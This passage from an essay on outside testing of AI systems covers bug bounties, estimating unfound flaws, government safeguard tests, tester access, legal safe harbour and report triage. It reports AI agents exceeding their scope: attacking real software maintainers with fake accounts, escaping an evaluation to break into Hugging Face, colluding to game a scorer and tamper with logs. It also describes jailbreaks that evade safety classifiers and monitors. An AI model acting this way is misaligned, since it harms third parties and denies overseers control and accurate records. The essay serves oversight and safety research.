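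Other omissions make outsiders look less useful than they are. Participants in the closed biology bounties can't publish what they find, and the same may be true of some invited evaluators. A developer may also repair a reported fault without mentioning the report. But problems that staff find and fix before release rarely become public either, so nobody can work out from published cases what share of all problems outsiders find.

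These cases show that outsiders with public access sometimes find important problems in systems that a well-funded developer has released. They can't show how often this happens, or whether outsiders would have found the same problems sooner with a larger bounty. The two most consequential cases, the GPT-4o update and emergent misalignment, involved no bounty. But most of today's safety bounties didn't exist in early 2025, so these two cases are weak evidence of what testers could find through those bounties now.

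### Estimating what remains unfound

A developer that keeps good records could estimate what share of problems its staff found by checking how many of the problems outsiders find were already in those records. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

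In an invented example, an internal team finds 40 problems, outsiders find 25 and 10 problems are on both lists. The staff had found 10 of the outsiders' 25 problems, or 40%. If that is typical, their 40 problems are 40% of the total:

total ≈ 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

Together the two groups have found 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different problems, so about 45 remain. If they had shared 20 problems instead of 10, the estimated total would be 50, and only five would remain. Frequent duplicates can annoy hunters and triage staff, but they are also a sign that the two groups may have found most of what they can find.

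Chance alone makes the estimate rough. If there were 100 problems and both groups searched at random, the number found by both would fall between 6 and 14 about 19 times in 20. Those overlaps would give estimates of the total from 167 down to 71.

A more serious error arises because some problems are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are really 200 problems, 20 of them easy and 180 hard:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
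|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that exist | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Found by staff | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Found by outsiders | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Found by both | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The totals for staff, outsiders and both are the same as before, so the simple formula again gives 100 problems, which would leave 45 unfound. In fact, 145 remain. The estimate is too low because staff found most of the easy problems and outsiders found half, so their lists overlap more than they would if all the problems were equally hard to find. If the developer could sort the problems by difficulty, it could apply the formula to the easy and hard ones separately and get the right answers, 16 × 10 / 8 = 20 easy problems and 24 × 15 / 2 = 180 hard ones. In practice it may not know which problems are hard, and with only two hard problems found by both staff and outsiders, the second estimate would be very uncertain.

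This error is likely in AI testing because staff and outsiders read the same papers and try the same published attacks, so they tend to find the same faults. Both groups may also have no real chance of finding a problem like emergent misalignment until someone thinks to test for it, and the overlap between their findings gives no information about problems that neither could have found.

Other errors push the estimate up. If a bounty sends outsiders to products that staff have hardly tested, the lists will overlap little even when few problems remain. The same happens if staff fix their 40 problems before the outsiders start, because the outsiders can no longer find them. Both groups should therefore test the same version, with the same scope, before anyone repairs it.

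The developer would also need a firm rule for deciding when two reports describe the same problem. If one triage worker counts ten differently worded jailbreaks as ten problems and another counts them as one, one worker's estimate could be several times the other's. A neutral judge could apply the same rule to both lists. The total still wouldn't measure severity, since the 45 problems left in the first example could all be rude replies or could include a working method for making a weapon.

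## What testers found when given more than API access

A few outside testers, most of them working for governments or the non-profit evaluator METR, have had much more access than an ordinary customer. They have worked with models without safeguards, the models' raw reasoning, design documents, internal records and the developer's staff. A skilled customer could have found some of what they found, but nobody could have found the rest through an API.

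### Government tests of safeguards in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described voluntary testing of their systems by two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain (UK AISI).

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user, relied least on special access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped the team understand how the system was built, but the team later attacked the released product. The team found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked them, but then combined them with a hijack of the agent. The full attack worked about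 half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

A skilled outsider with a subscription could probably have found this attack. CAISI's team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search for it. But an outsider would have needed to know both ordinary software security and AI agents, and to keep working on two flaws that looked harmless. A bounty would have paid nothing until the outsider had a working attack. OpenAI's later safety bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time, so this attack might have only just qualified.

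UK AISI had deeper access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025. UK AISI and US CAISI had similar access to Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, as described in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

| | OpenAI, for UK AISI | Anthropic, for both institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Helpful-only versions | Versions ranging from no safeguards to full safeguards |
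| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Several early versions of the classifiers |
| Signals from the safeguards | The written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse | Classifier scores in real time |
| Documents | Internal policy on biological misuse; details of safeguard design | Safeguard design, known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules |
| Contact with staff | Meetings about once a week | Daily contact at critical times |

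OpenAI also switched off some of its safeguards and its system for banning accounts, and built special configurations for UK AISI to test.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described universal jailbreaks that got past the monitoring, and OpenAI used these jailbreaks to measure and improve the monitoring. Others described configuration errors that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed the flaws by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and training its classifiers further.

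OpenAI says that some of these failures would have been "much more difficult" to find without UK AISI's access and expertise. By the end of the most intensive period, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have triggered so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned the account. UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had turned off the bans. An ordinary user might have found one of the configuration errors by chance but couldn't have seen that moderation had failed to trigger.

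Deep access can give the developer a head start on attackers, because the released product may contain the same weakness that a privileged tester finds, and attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts. Fixing a flaw may still seem less urgent if only a privileged tester can find it. Atefi and colleagues make a similar argument about browser bugs, that a report is worth less when no attacker would have found the flaw.

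Anthropic lists several kinds of flaw but gives no total. The government testers misled early classifiers with false statements, disguised harmful requests by encoding them or splitting them into fragments, and built a program that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. This repair was more thorough than the warnings and blocked tools that companies used in response to Guan's attack on coding agents.

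These attacks work through text, so a bounty hunter could in principle have sent the same inputs. The extra access made the attacks easier to find, because the government testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then add safeguards step by step. They could also see from the classifier scores whether a change had brought them closer to a working attack.

None of the 183 participants in Anthropic's first classifier bounty found a universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours, while the government testers found several. But the two groups tested different versions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the government testers spent. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model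 generations. Participants in the public attack on Anthropic's classifiers took much longer, finding one in about 3,700 hours. The department doesn't say which systems its testers attacked or what access they had, so access may account for only part of the difference.

Most of the detail about this work comes from the companies. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits "non-public tooling and safeguard details" and refers readers to the companies' posts. So does NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from the US standards agency that houses CAISI. In their statements, neither institute gives its own count of the flaws or says whether any remained unfixed.

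### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

UK AISI published far more about its test of GPT-6 Astra, which it received before OpenAI released the model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model would attack outsiders when it got stuck on a security exercise. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into software that the target uses, which can harm everyone else who installs that software.

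The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios. In each one, an agent had to break into a specified system, earlier attempts had failed, and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. The instructions listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack, and the internet wasn't among them. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the response to every command, so no command reached a real network. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns per run, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

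Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. In a typical attack, Astra found that the target used some open-source software, wrote malicious code for it, created a fake account and tried to persuade the software's maintainer to accept the code. Many runs ended while Astra was still trying to create the account, so longer runs might have produced more complete attacks.

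In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early tests, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

An outsider wouldn't have needed many attempts to see this behaviour. If every run had a 29.2% chance of a complete attack, ten runs would have a 97% chance of producing at least one:

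1 − (1 − 0.292)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The researchers based the test on Petri, an open-source auditing program, and anyone who runs an agent can see its commands. But customers couldn't use Astra before its release, and afterwards the classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. A customer who ran the same test would have learned much more about the classifiers than about the model behind them. The model's own behaviour matters when the classifiers fail or someone turns them off, as developers and evaluators do for their own tests.

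The researchers could also read Astra's raw reasoning. In the ten scenarios with the most misbehaviour, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated the reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. A tester with access to only the messages and commands would have seen an agent ask, receive what looked like consent and go ahead.

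The reasoning also revealed the test's main weakness. Astra often discussed whether its surroundings were real, and it sometimes justified an attack by saying they were simulated. Some of its evidence was wrong, such as its claim that a file's fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, when it had 64. Souly and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the increase over earlier models came from Astra suspecting a simulation. Without the reasoning, a tester would have had little way of knowing about this problem.

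OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, based on its own tests, instead describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be accurate, because a model can improve in most situations and get worse in the one UK AISI chose. UK AISI based its scenarios on recent incidents in which agents had attacked real outsiders. So part of its contribution was choosing a different situation to test, which an API tester could also have done.

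Tests of what a model can do depend even more on turning off its safeguards. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the cost of a typical run with the newer model at $168. A bounty hunter could pay that, but the public product's safeguards are meant to stop her from getting the same result. UK AISI's figures are limited because the network had no human defenders and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended.

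### A model that attacked after calling the attack harmful

In July 2026, models that UK AISI was testing took actions against real people and organisations. UK AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one long sequence. The model submitted malicious code to a real person's software project, created fake accounts to pressure him to accept it, and tried to mislead other people's AI coding assistants.

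In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 had described the man as a fictional character in the exercise. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that he was real and had nothing to do with the test. After about four such edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run they observed. Even when they added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

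Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. Bounty hunters could miss this problem, because the easiest way to test a model is to ask it questions. A tester who interviewed Mythos 5 about the attack would have been reassured. She would have seen the problem only by giving the model a long, difficult task and watching what it did.

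An API allows that sort of test, at least when the model is on sale and no classifier blocks the test. But it wouldn't have shown the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to attack. In the original incident and the later experiments, the researchers found the model using poor arguments to conclude that its target wasn't real. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues worry that reasoning like this could also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model in one of the company's own incidents, because the bad reasoning made its actions look justified.

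### Agents inside OpenAI's own evaluation

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal security evaluation. Nobody could have discovered this by testing a public product. The behaviour depended on many agents working on the same internal test, and OpenAI held the records of what they did. Hugging Face could see the break-in from its side but not what the agents had been trying to achieve.

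Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the same title that from 7 to 13 July about 1,200 agents, each running in a separate environment, used a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours, agents had found a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

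These findings came from internal records that no bounty hunter could have seen. The investigators still had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information, as *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes. Theirs was the only outside investigation of the incident.

METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. This is reassuring about OpenAI's redactions, but it doesn't make up for the other restrictions. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't change one detail and see whether the main model would do it again, as UK AISI later did with Mythos 5. In that respect they had less freedom than an ordinary customer, who can ask a released model anything and publish the reply unless she has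 signed a confidentiality agreement.

According to The Decoder, METR has since called for deeper investigations, in which outside researchers would find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would deal with the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry that could establish the basic facts sooner. The law didn't require OpenAI to allow either kind of investigation. California's SB 53 makes developers report "critical safety incidents", but it defines these narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk, and this incident didn't qualify.

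### European terms and the developers' pledges

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers who sign it to give external evaluators appropriate access to a model, appropriate information about it and enough time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these standards to their own access levels, AL1 to AL3, and suggest AL1 for a minor update and AL3 for a model with a step change in abilities. A developer could defend a less generous reading. The terms concern evaluators who assess a model's risks, so bounty hunters gain little from them.

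Under AEF-1, a separate standard, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are evaluating. This is a more useful test because it ties access to the question the evaluator is trying to answer.

Neither company's account of the 2025 safeguard tests mentions giving the testers weights or activations. The tests are therefore evidence for the value of unfiltered models, classifier scores, documents and helpful staff, all of which a developer can provide without letting testers inspect the model's internals.

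In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could examine a model or an internal test before anything went wrong, whereas the Hugging Face investigators arrived weeks after the event.

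The best-documented steps since then concern particular tests and incidents. For the Mythos 5 inquiry, Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. UK AISI is also giving METR the transcripts and the access it needs for an independent review. UK AISI's December results show that it could test OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's safeguards disabled. All of this helps, but an embedded evaluator would need an ongoing right to look around the company. The pledges will be much more useful if the evaluators can choose their own questions and publish the answers without the company's approval.

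### The price of deeper access

Developers can withdraw voluntary access at any time. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing in September 2026 but promised to provide it later. By November, UK AISI had included the model in its published experiments, but eWeek notes that the institute had missed the period before launch when Anthropic could still change the safeguards. Anyone with a public API account can at least test a product on the day it goes on sale.

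Brundage and colleagues describe this dependence as normal. Developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts, whose terms are rarely public, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The paper recommends standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, as well as public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. It also ranks audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. The best current audits reach only the lowest level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which isn't yet feasible, so even a tester with generous access has to take some things on trust.

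Small teams also leave a lot untested. Souly and colleagues write that they looked for one specific kind of misbehaviour in a limited number of scenarios, and are very unlikely to have found every relevant kind. A thousand customers would try many more situations, even if they understood less of what they saw. Time is often short, though the safeguard tests of 2025 ran for months. And when confidentiality limits the full transcripts to a few people, other researchers can't check how those people interpreted them.

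The July incident at UK AISI shows a more direct risk, which is that a model without its usual filters can do real damage if the test environment has a security flaw. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a public service to make a server in its test environment, with attack code on it, reachable from the internet. The set-up didn't work, and OpenAI knows of no evidence that it affected anyone. UK AISI noticed on 28 July, when its security monitoring picked up an unusual data transfer. Järviniemi and colleagues say the institute has since strengthened its test environments and added monitoring. UK AISI described some of the changes and the remaining work in an update on 1 October. OpenAI said in August that it would give outside testing partners recommended security controls for riskier evaluations.

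Such precautions are sensible, but they favour large institutions. A university group or a freelance researcher may not be able to run a secure test environment and monitor it around the clock. If developers require that from everyone who wants an unfiltered agent, the number of people with deep access will stay small. The requirement makes less sense for a chat model with no tools, which can't break into anything by itself, although it can still give dangerous information to its tester.

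### Why the cases don't isolate access

The testers in these cases who had more access also had many other advantages, so it is unclear how much the access itself helped. UK AISI's team for the OpenAI work included both specialists in attacking AI systems and specialists in biosecurity. Government testers had knowledge of national security that few bounty hunters have. They could ask the developer's engineers what a strange result meant, have a new configuration built to follow it up, and return to the same systems for months. Anthropic credits the access, the documents, the scores and the long collaboration together, and its account gives no way to separate their effects.

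The systems also differed, because government testers attacked some prototype safeguards, which may have been easier to break than the products bounty hunters get. And both companies were describing successful partnerships with governments they want to work with, so they had little reason to discuss access that turned out to be useless.

Controlled comparisons avoid some of these problems, although they use artificial faults. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* cites an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access didn't. The result supports giving testers deeper access, but it doesn't show whether the weights, the training data or both made the difference, and one team's failure is weak evidence about what other teams could do with API access.

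A developer could measure the effect of one kind of access on real safeguards by using a bounty it already runs. Suppose Anthropic accepted 60 people into its biology programme and picked 30 at random to see classifier scores, with the same questions and deadline for everyone. If they worked 40 hours each, each group would put in 1,200 hours. Counting universal jailbreaks probably wouldn't be enough. At the rate of one per 3,700 hours from the public demonstration, a group without scores would have about a 72% chance of finding none:

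e^(−1,200/3,700) ≈ 0.72

Anthropic could instead compare how many of the questions each person got the model to answer, which would show smaller differences. It has already trusted government testers with these scores.

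## What happens to a report: legal protection, triage and publication

A tester's finding is useful only once it reaches someone who believes it and can fix the fault. Some never get that far. The tester may keep quiet for fear of losing her account, or tell only one of several companies whose models share the fault. Staff may also mistakenly reject a valid report.

### Permission to test

In a developer's logs, a tester who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions to see whether it refuses looks much like someone who wants the instructions. If the terms of service forbid such requests, the developer can suspend her account or threaten to sue. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. They noted that Congress encouraged companies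 to protect security research, but not AI safety research. They called for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith under stated rules.

Nobody can count the tests that an implied threat prevents, but testers do risk losing their accounts. UK AISI's attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards would probably have got an ordinary account banned, so a freelance tester doing the same work might have lost access before finding anything to report.

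In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer thinks this policy may not apply to all AI research. A tester who shows that a model flatters its users, for example, hasn't found a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing her or closing her account.

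HackerOne (2026) tried to fill this gap in January 2026 with the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that companies on its platform can adopt. A company that adopts it promises to take no legal action over good-faith AI research, make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and support a researcher if a third party makes a claim against her. HackerOne doesn't specify in its announcement whether those exceptions protect researchers from suspension. In its guidance, it adds that a company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith and can't withdraw the protection afterwards. Adopting the wording doesn't widen a bounty's scope, so a tester could be protected from a lawsuit over a jailbreak but still earn nothing for reporting it.

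### Who offers protection in 2026

It is unclear whether any major AI developer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. Companies have to opt in to it, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default in new programmes. HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the AI version, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a self-published count of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account, found the older safe harbour in 171 of them, or 29%. It gives no figure for the AI version. HackerOne's record of the policy for Anthropic's security disclosure programme, Anthropic (2026), marked the older protection as active on 7 May and left the field for the AI version empty. Anthropic had by then stopped accepting reports there and was sending researchers to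 a new programme, which may have a different setting.

The developers' own promises mostly cover research on their websites and servers. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) not to take legal action over good-faith security research, but this doesn't cover red-teaming or adversarial testing of its models. It welcomes jailbreak reports by email but makes no written promise about how it will treat the testing behind them. The policy doesn't mention account suspension, and Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith, a practice HackerOne advises against. Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty are in a better position because Anthropic gives them a separate model alias for authorised red-teaming.

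In a 2024 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI promised safe harbour for vulnerability research that followed the rules, but the programme excludes model safety issues. OpenAI didn't mention legal protection when it announced its safety bounty in 2026, although that programme pays for ways to evade suspensions and bans, and a tester may have to get an account restricted before testing such a method. An audit of companies' disclosure policies, diostatus (2026), found no promise to refrain from legal action in the rules of Google's main reward programme. The audit rates its confidence in that entry as medium, and the entry doesn't cover Google's separate AI programme.

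Judging by these documents, people who look uninvited for jailbreaks in a live model have the least protection, though they may be the outsiders most likely to try something the developer didn't plan for.

Even a generous safe harbour can cover only systems the company controls, and agents often work across several companies' systems. Guan, for instance, hijacked Anthropic's and Google's coding agents through text on GitHub. OpenAI tells bounty hunters who test its agents' connections to third-party tools to follow those tools' terms of service.

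A company also can't waive criminal law. If a tester gets an image model to produce sexual images of children, she may commit a crime just by keeping the evidence or sending it to the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that few of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed give any guidance on this.

### One flaw, several developers

A jailbreak or prompt injection often works on more than one company's model, as Gray Swan's contests showed. But of the twelve reporting forms Longpre and colleagues surveyed, the four run by AI developers accept reports only about the developer's own systems. The other eight, run by incident databases and by bodies that coordinate the repair of software flaws, accept reports about anyone's system. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even more didn't know about the coordinating bodies.

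Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which adds to the confusion. Anthropic's website gives one address for jailbreak reports, while its old HackerOne rules gave another.

Suppose a tester wants to warn Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security team and the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that passes software flaws on to the companies affected. She would have to fill in at least 30 required fields on four forms:

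5 + 8 + 4 + 13 = 30

Much of the information would be the same on each form. If she stops after the first, the other companies will probably not hear about the flaw.

Anthropic asks security researchers to report a flaw separately to every affected company and promises never to restrict such reports. Participants in its jailbreak bounty, however, need its permission to share a jailbreak with anyone else. The more open rule would be more useful for jailbreaks, which may also work on competitors' models, than for a flaw like a misconfigured server, which usually affects only one company.

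### A single form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, so that a tester could write one report and send it to everyone concerned. She first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs her to the proper authorities and she can't use it to submit the report. Her other two answers determine which questions she sees next. Only six fields are required, but she can fill in up to 30, including the model version and access channel, which developers say they need.

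She can then download the report and send it herself, or choose from a list of suggested recipients. When she names a model, the list includes its developer and relevant coordinators and incident databases. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can load it into their own tracking systems. By default FLARE-AI doesn't store reports on a server, which avoids creating a central archive of unrepaired flaws for attackers to steal.

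With such a system, Guan could have sent one report to Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and to the makers of similar agents he hadn't tested.

There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, and the designers fixed problems they pointed out, such as ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options. Nobody has yet measured whether people report more flaws with it or whether staff sort the reports faster. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped to develop it, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports, but a company that accepts a report can still ignore it. Sending a report to more organisations also increases the risk that one of them leaks an unrepaired flaw. FLARE-AI would help least with the biological jailbreaks that earn the largest rewards, because bounty hunters bound by a confidentiality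 agreement would need permission to send a report to anyone else.

### Letting a model read the reports first

Someone has to decide whether each report is true. A language model could do a first reading cheaply. Gray Swan's 2025 contest used an automated judge to give quick verdicts, but it only checked whether an agent had done a specified thing. In an open bounty, staff also have to judge whether a flaw is in scope and serious enough to matter.

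In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this harder task. They collected 9,942 published reports of software flaws from HackerOne, of which companies had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. They then had GPT-5 label each report in a test set of 1,989 as valid or invalid. It correctly labelled 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, lower than the 86% it would have scored by accepting every report. DeepSeek identified 44% of the invalid reports but wrongly rejected more of the valid ones than GPT-5 did.

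GPT-5 did much better with examples. For reports about leaked information, the most common type, the researchers sorted past rejections by reason and showed GPT-5 the three old reports most similar to each new one, with the reason for any rejection. The share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29% to 86%. Giving it the company's list of covered products instead raised the share only to 33% and made it reject more valid reports.

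To see what these rates would mean for staff, suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports, of which 200 are valid:

| First reader | Valid reports passed to staff | Invalid reports passed to staff | Valid reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| GPT-5 alone | 174 | 566 | 26 |
| GPT-5 with past examples | 178 | 115 | 22 |

With the examples, staff would have only 293 reports to read, but they would never see 22 valid ones unless someone checked the rejections. A single lost report could describe a universal jailbreak. It would therefore be safer to use a model to decide which reports staff read first than to let it make the final decision.

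This method would also be hard to apply to AI safety bounties. It depends on an archive of past decisions and the reasons for them, and safety programmes are new and mostly confidential. Newer models may judge reports better than GPT-5, but they would still need information about how a particular company decides borderline cases.

Human reviewers aren't fully consistent either. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of nearly identical reports that received different verdicts. The hunter with the higher HackerOne reputation got the better verdict in 60% of the pairs, and the hunter with the lower reputation did in 25%. The researchers suggest that reviewers are more lenient with people they trust.

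Their evidence for this is weak, because HackerOne raises hunters' reputations when companies accept their reports, so good verdicts also produce good reputations. The two reports in a pair could also concern different companies' products. For example, Palo Alto Software fixed a flaw that the Kubernetes project had judged harmless on its own site because no sensitive action was at risk there, and both decisions may have been right. Possible bias is still a concern for safety bounties, because more of the verdicts depend on judgement and many of the best-placed experts, such as doctors or biologists, have no reputation as hackers.

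### When AI writes the reports

AI has also made reports much easier to produce. Zheng and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Daniel Stenberg, founder of the widely used data-transfer program curl, complained publicly about AI-generated reports that wasted reviewers' time. Many such reports sound credible but contain invented evidence, and disproving one may take hours.

Some of the strain is older than the flood of AI reports. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review*, asked 90 open-source maintainers to rate the difficulties of handling bounty reports. The worst were pressure to review reports, and bounty hunters who cared more about money or getting a flaw into the public CVE catalogue than about making the software safer.

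Useful AI-generated reports also take time to check. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) analyses a two-week search of Firefox's code by Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities from them, 14 of them severe. This is a good result, but reviewers had about five reports to check for each confirmed vulnerability. If an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour and each report takes between half an hour and two hours, checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per confirmed vulnerability. These costs are illustrative and don't come from Mozilla. At similar rates, a developer would spend more on checking for each valid report than the $250 reward that OpenAI's safety bounty had been paying.

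Some companies have changed their rules. By May 2026, Google had revised its rewards for flaws in Android and Chrome to favour reports with the most security value. Pesoli and colleagues interpret this change as a response to cheaper AI-assisted searching. On HackerOne, Anthropic required a working demonstration and reserved the right to close false or theoretical reports written by AI. Its website policy of February 2025 has no such rule. pwnkit found that 135 of the 590 HackerOne programmes it could see had paused submissions. It doesn't give their reasons, so the pauses aren't evidence of a surge in AI-written reports.

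Whether AI safety bounties have the same problem is unknown. OpenAI doesn't publish the safety reports it rejects, so an outsider can't tell how many of them were AI-generated or how long staff took to read them.

Developers have an advantage over open-source volunteers because they run the model. If a hunter submits an invented conversation, staff can look for it in her account's logs. A real conversation in which the model gives a convincing but useless recipe would be harder to assess, because an expert has to read it, and a hunter with a script could submit hundreds.

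### What secrecy protects

Keeping a flaw secret until the developer repairs it clearly protects users. The maintainers in Ayala and colleagues' survey rated private disclosure as one of the two most important benefits of a bounty platform, and they particularly valued keeping communications private until a patch was public.

Secrecy after a repair is easier to justify for AI than for ordinary software, because repairs to a model are often partial. Suppose a published jailbreak used to work half the time, and retraining has cut this to one time in twenty. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts still has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once:

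1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

A jailbreak may also work on another company's model that nobody has patched. A fixed publication deadline, such as the 90 days common in software, would therefore be risky for a jailbreak that extracts help with biological weapons.

But secrecy also keeps the developers of those other models from learning that they have something to repair. The confidentiality agreement silences people who would have warned them, but it doesn't bind a malicious person, who may discover the same method independently.

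Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking repairs. Guan was free to tell a journalist that Anthropic's repair to its coding agent was probably incomplete. If a participant in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty noticed a similar weakness in a repair, they could tell Anthropic but would need its permission to tell customers or regulators. Anthropic might respond well, but outsiders couldn't know whether it had.

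People outside the companies also can't count what testers find through safety bounties. Atefi and colleagues' comparison of staff with outsiders and Zheng and colleagues' study of rejected reports both relied on public records. There are no such public records for the closed biology bounties, so researchers can't tell whether a higher reward brought in better reports or whether staff keep rejecting the same kind of valid finding.

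### Between silence and full publication

Developers can choose from several arrangements between telling nobody and publishing everything.

| Arrangement | Risk of misuse | Benefit to other developers | Check on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent silence | Lowest, unless someone rediscovers the method | None | Only the developer's own |
| Private sharing with affected developers | Low, but grows with each recipient | They can test and repair their own models | Other developers may spot a weak repair |
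| Publishing dates, counts and results without the method | Low | They know what kind of weakness to look for | Outsiders can see what the developer claims |
| Publishing the method after repair | High if the repair is partial or other models are still vulnerable | They can test and repair, but so can attackers exploit | Anyone can test the repair |

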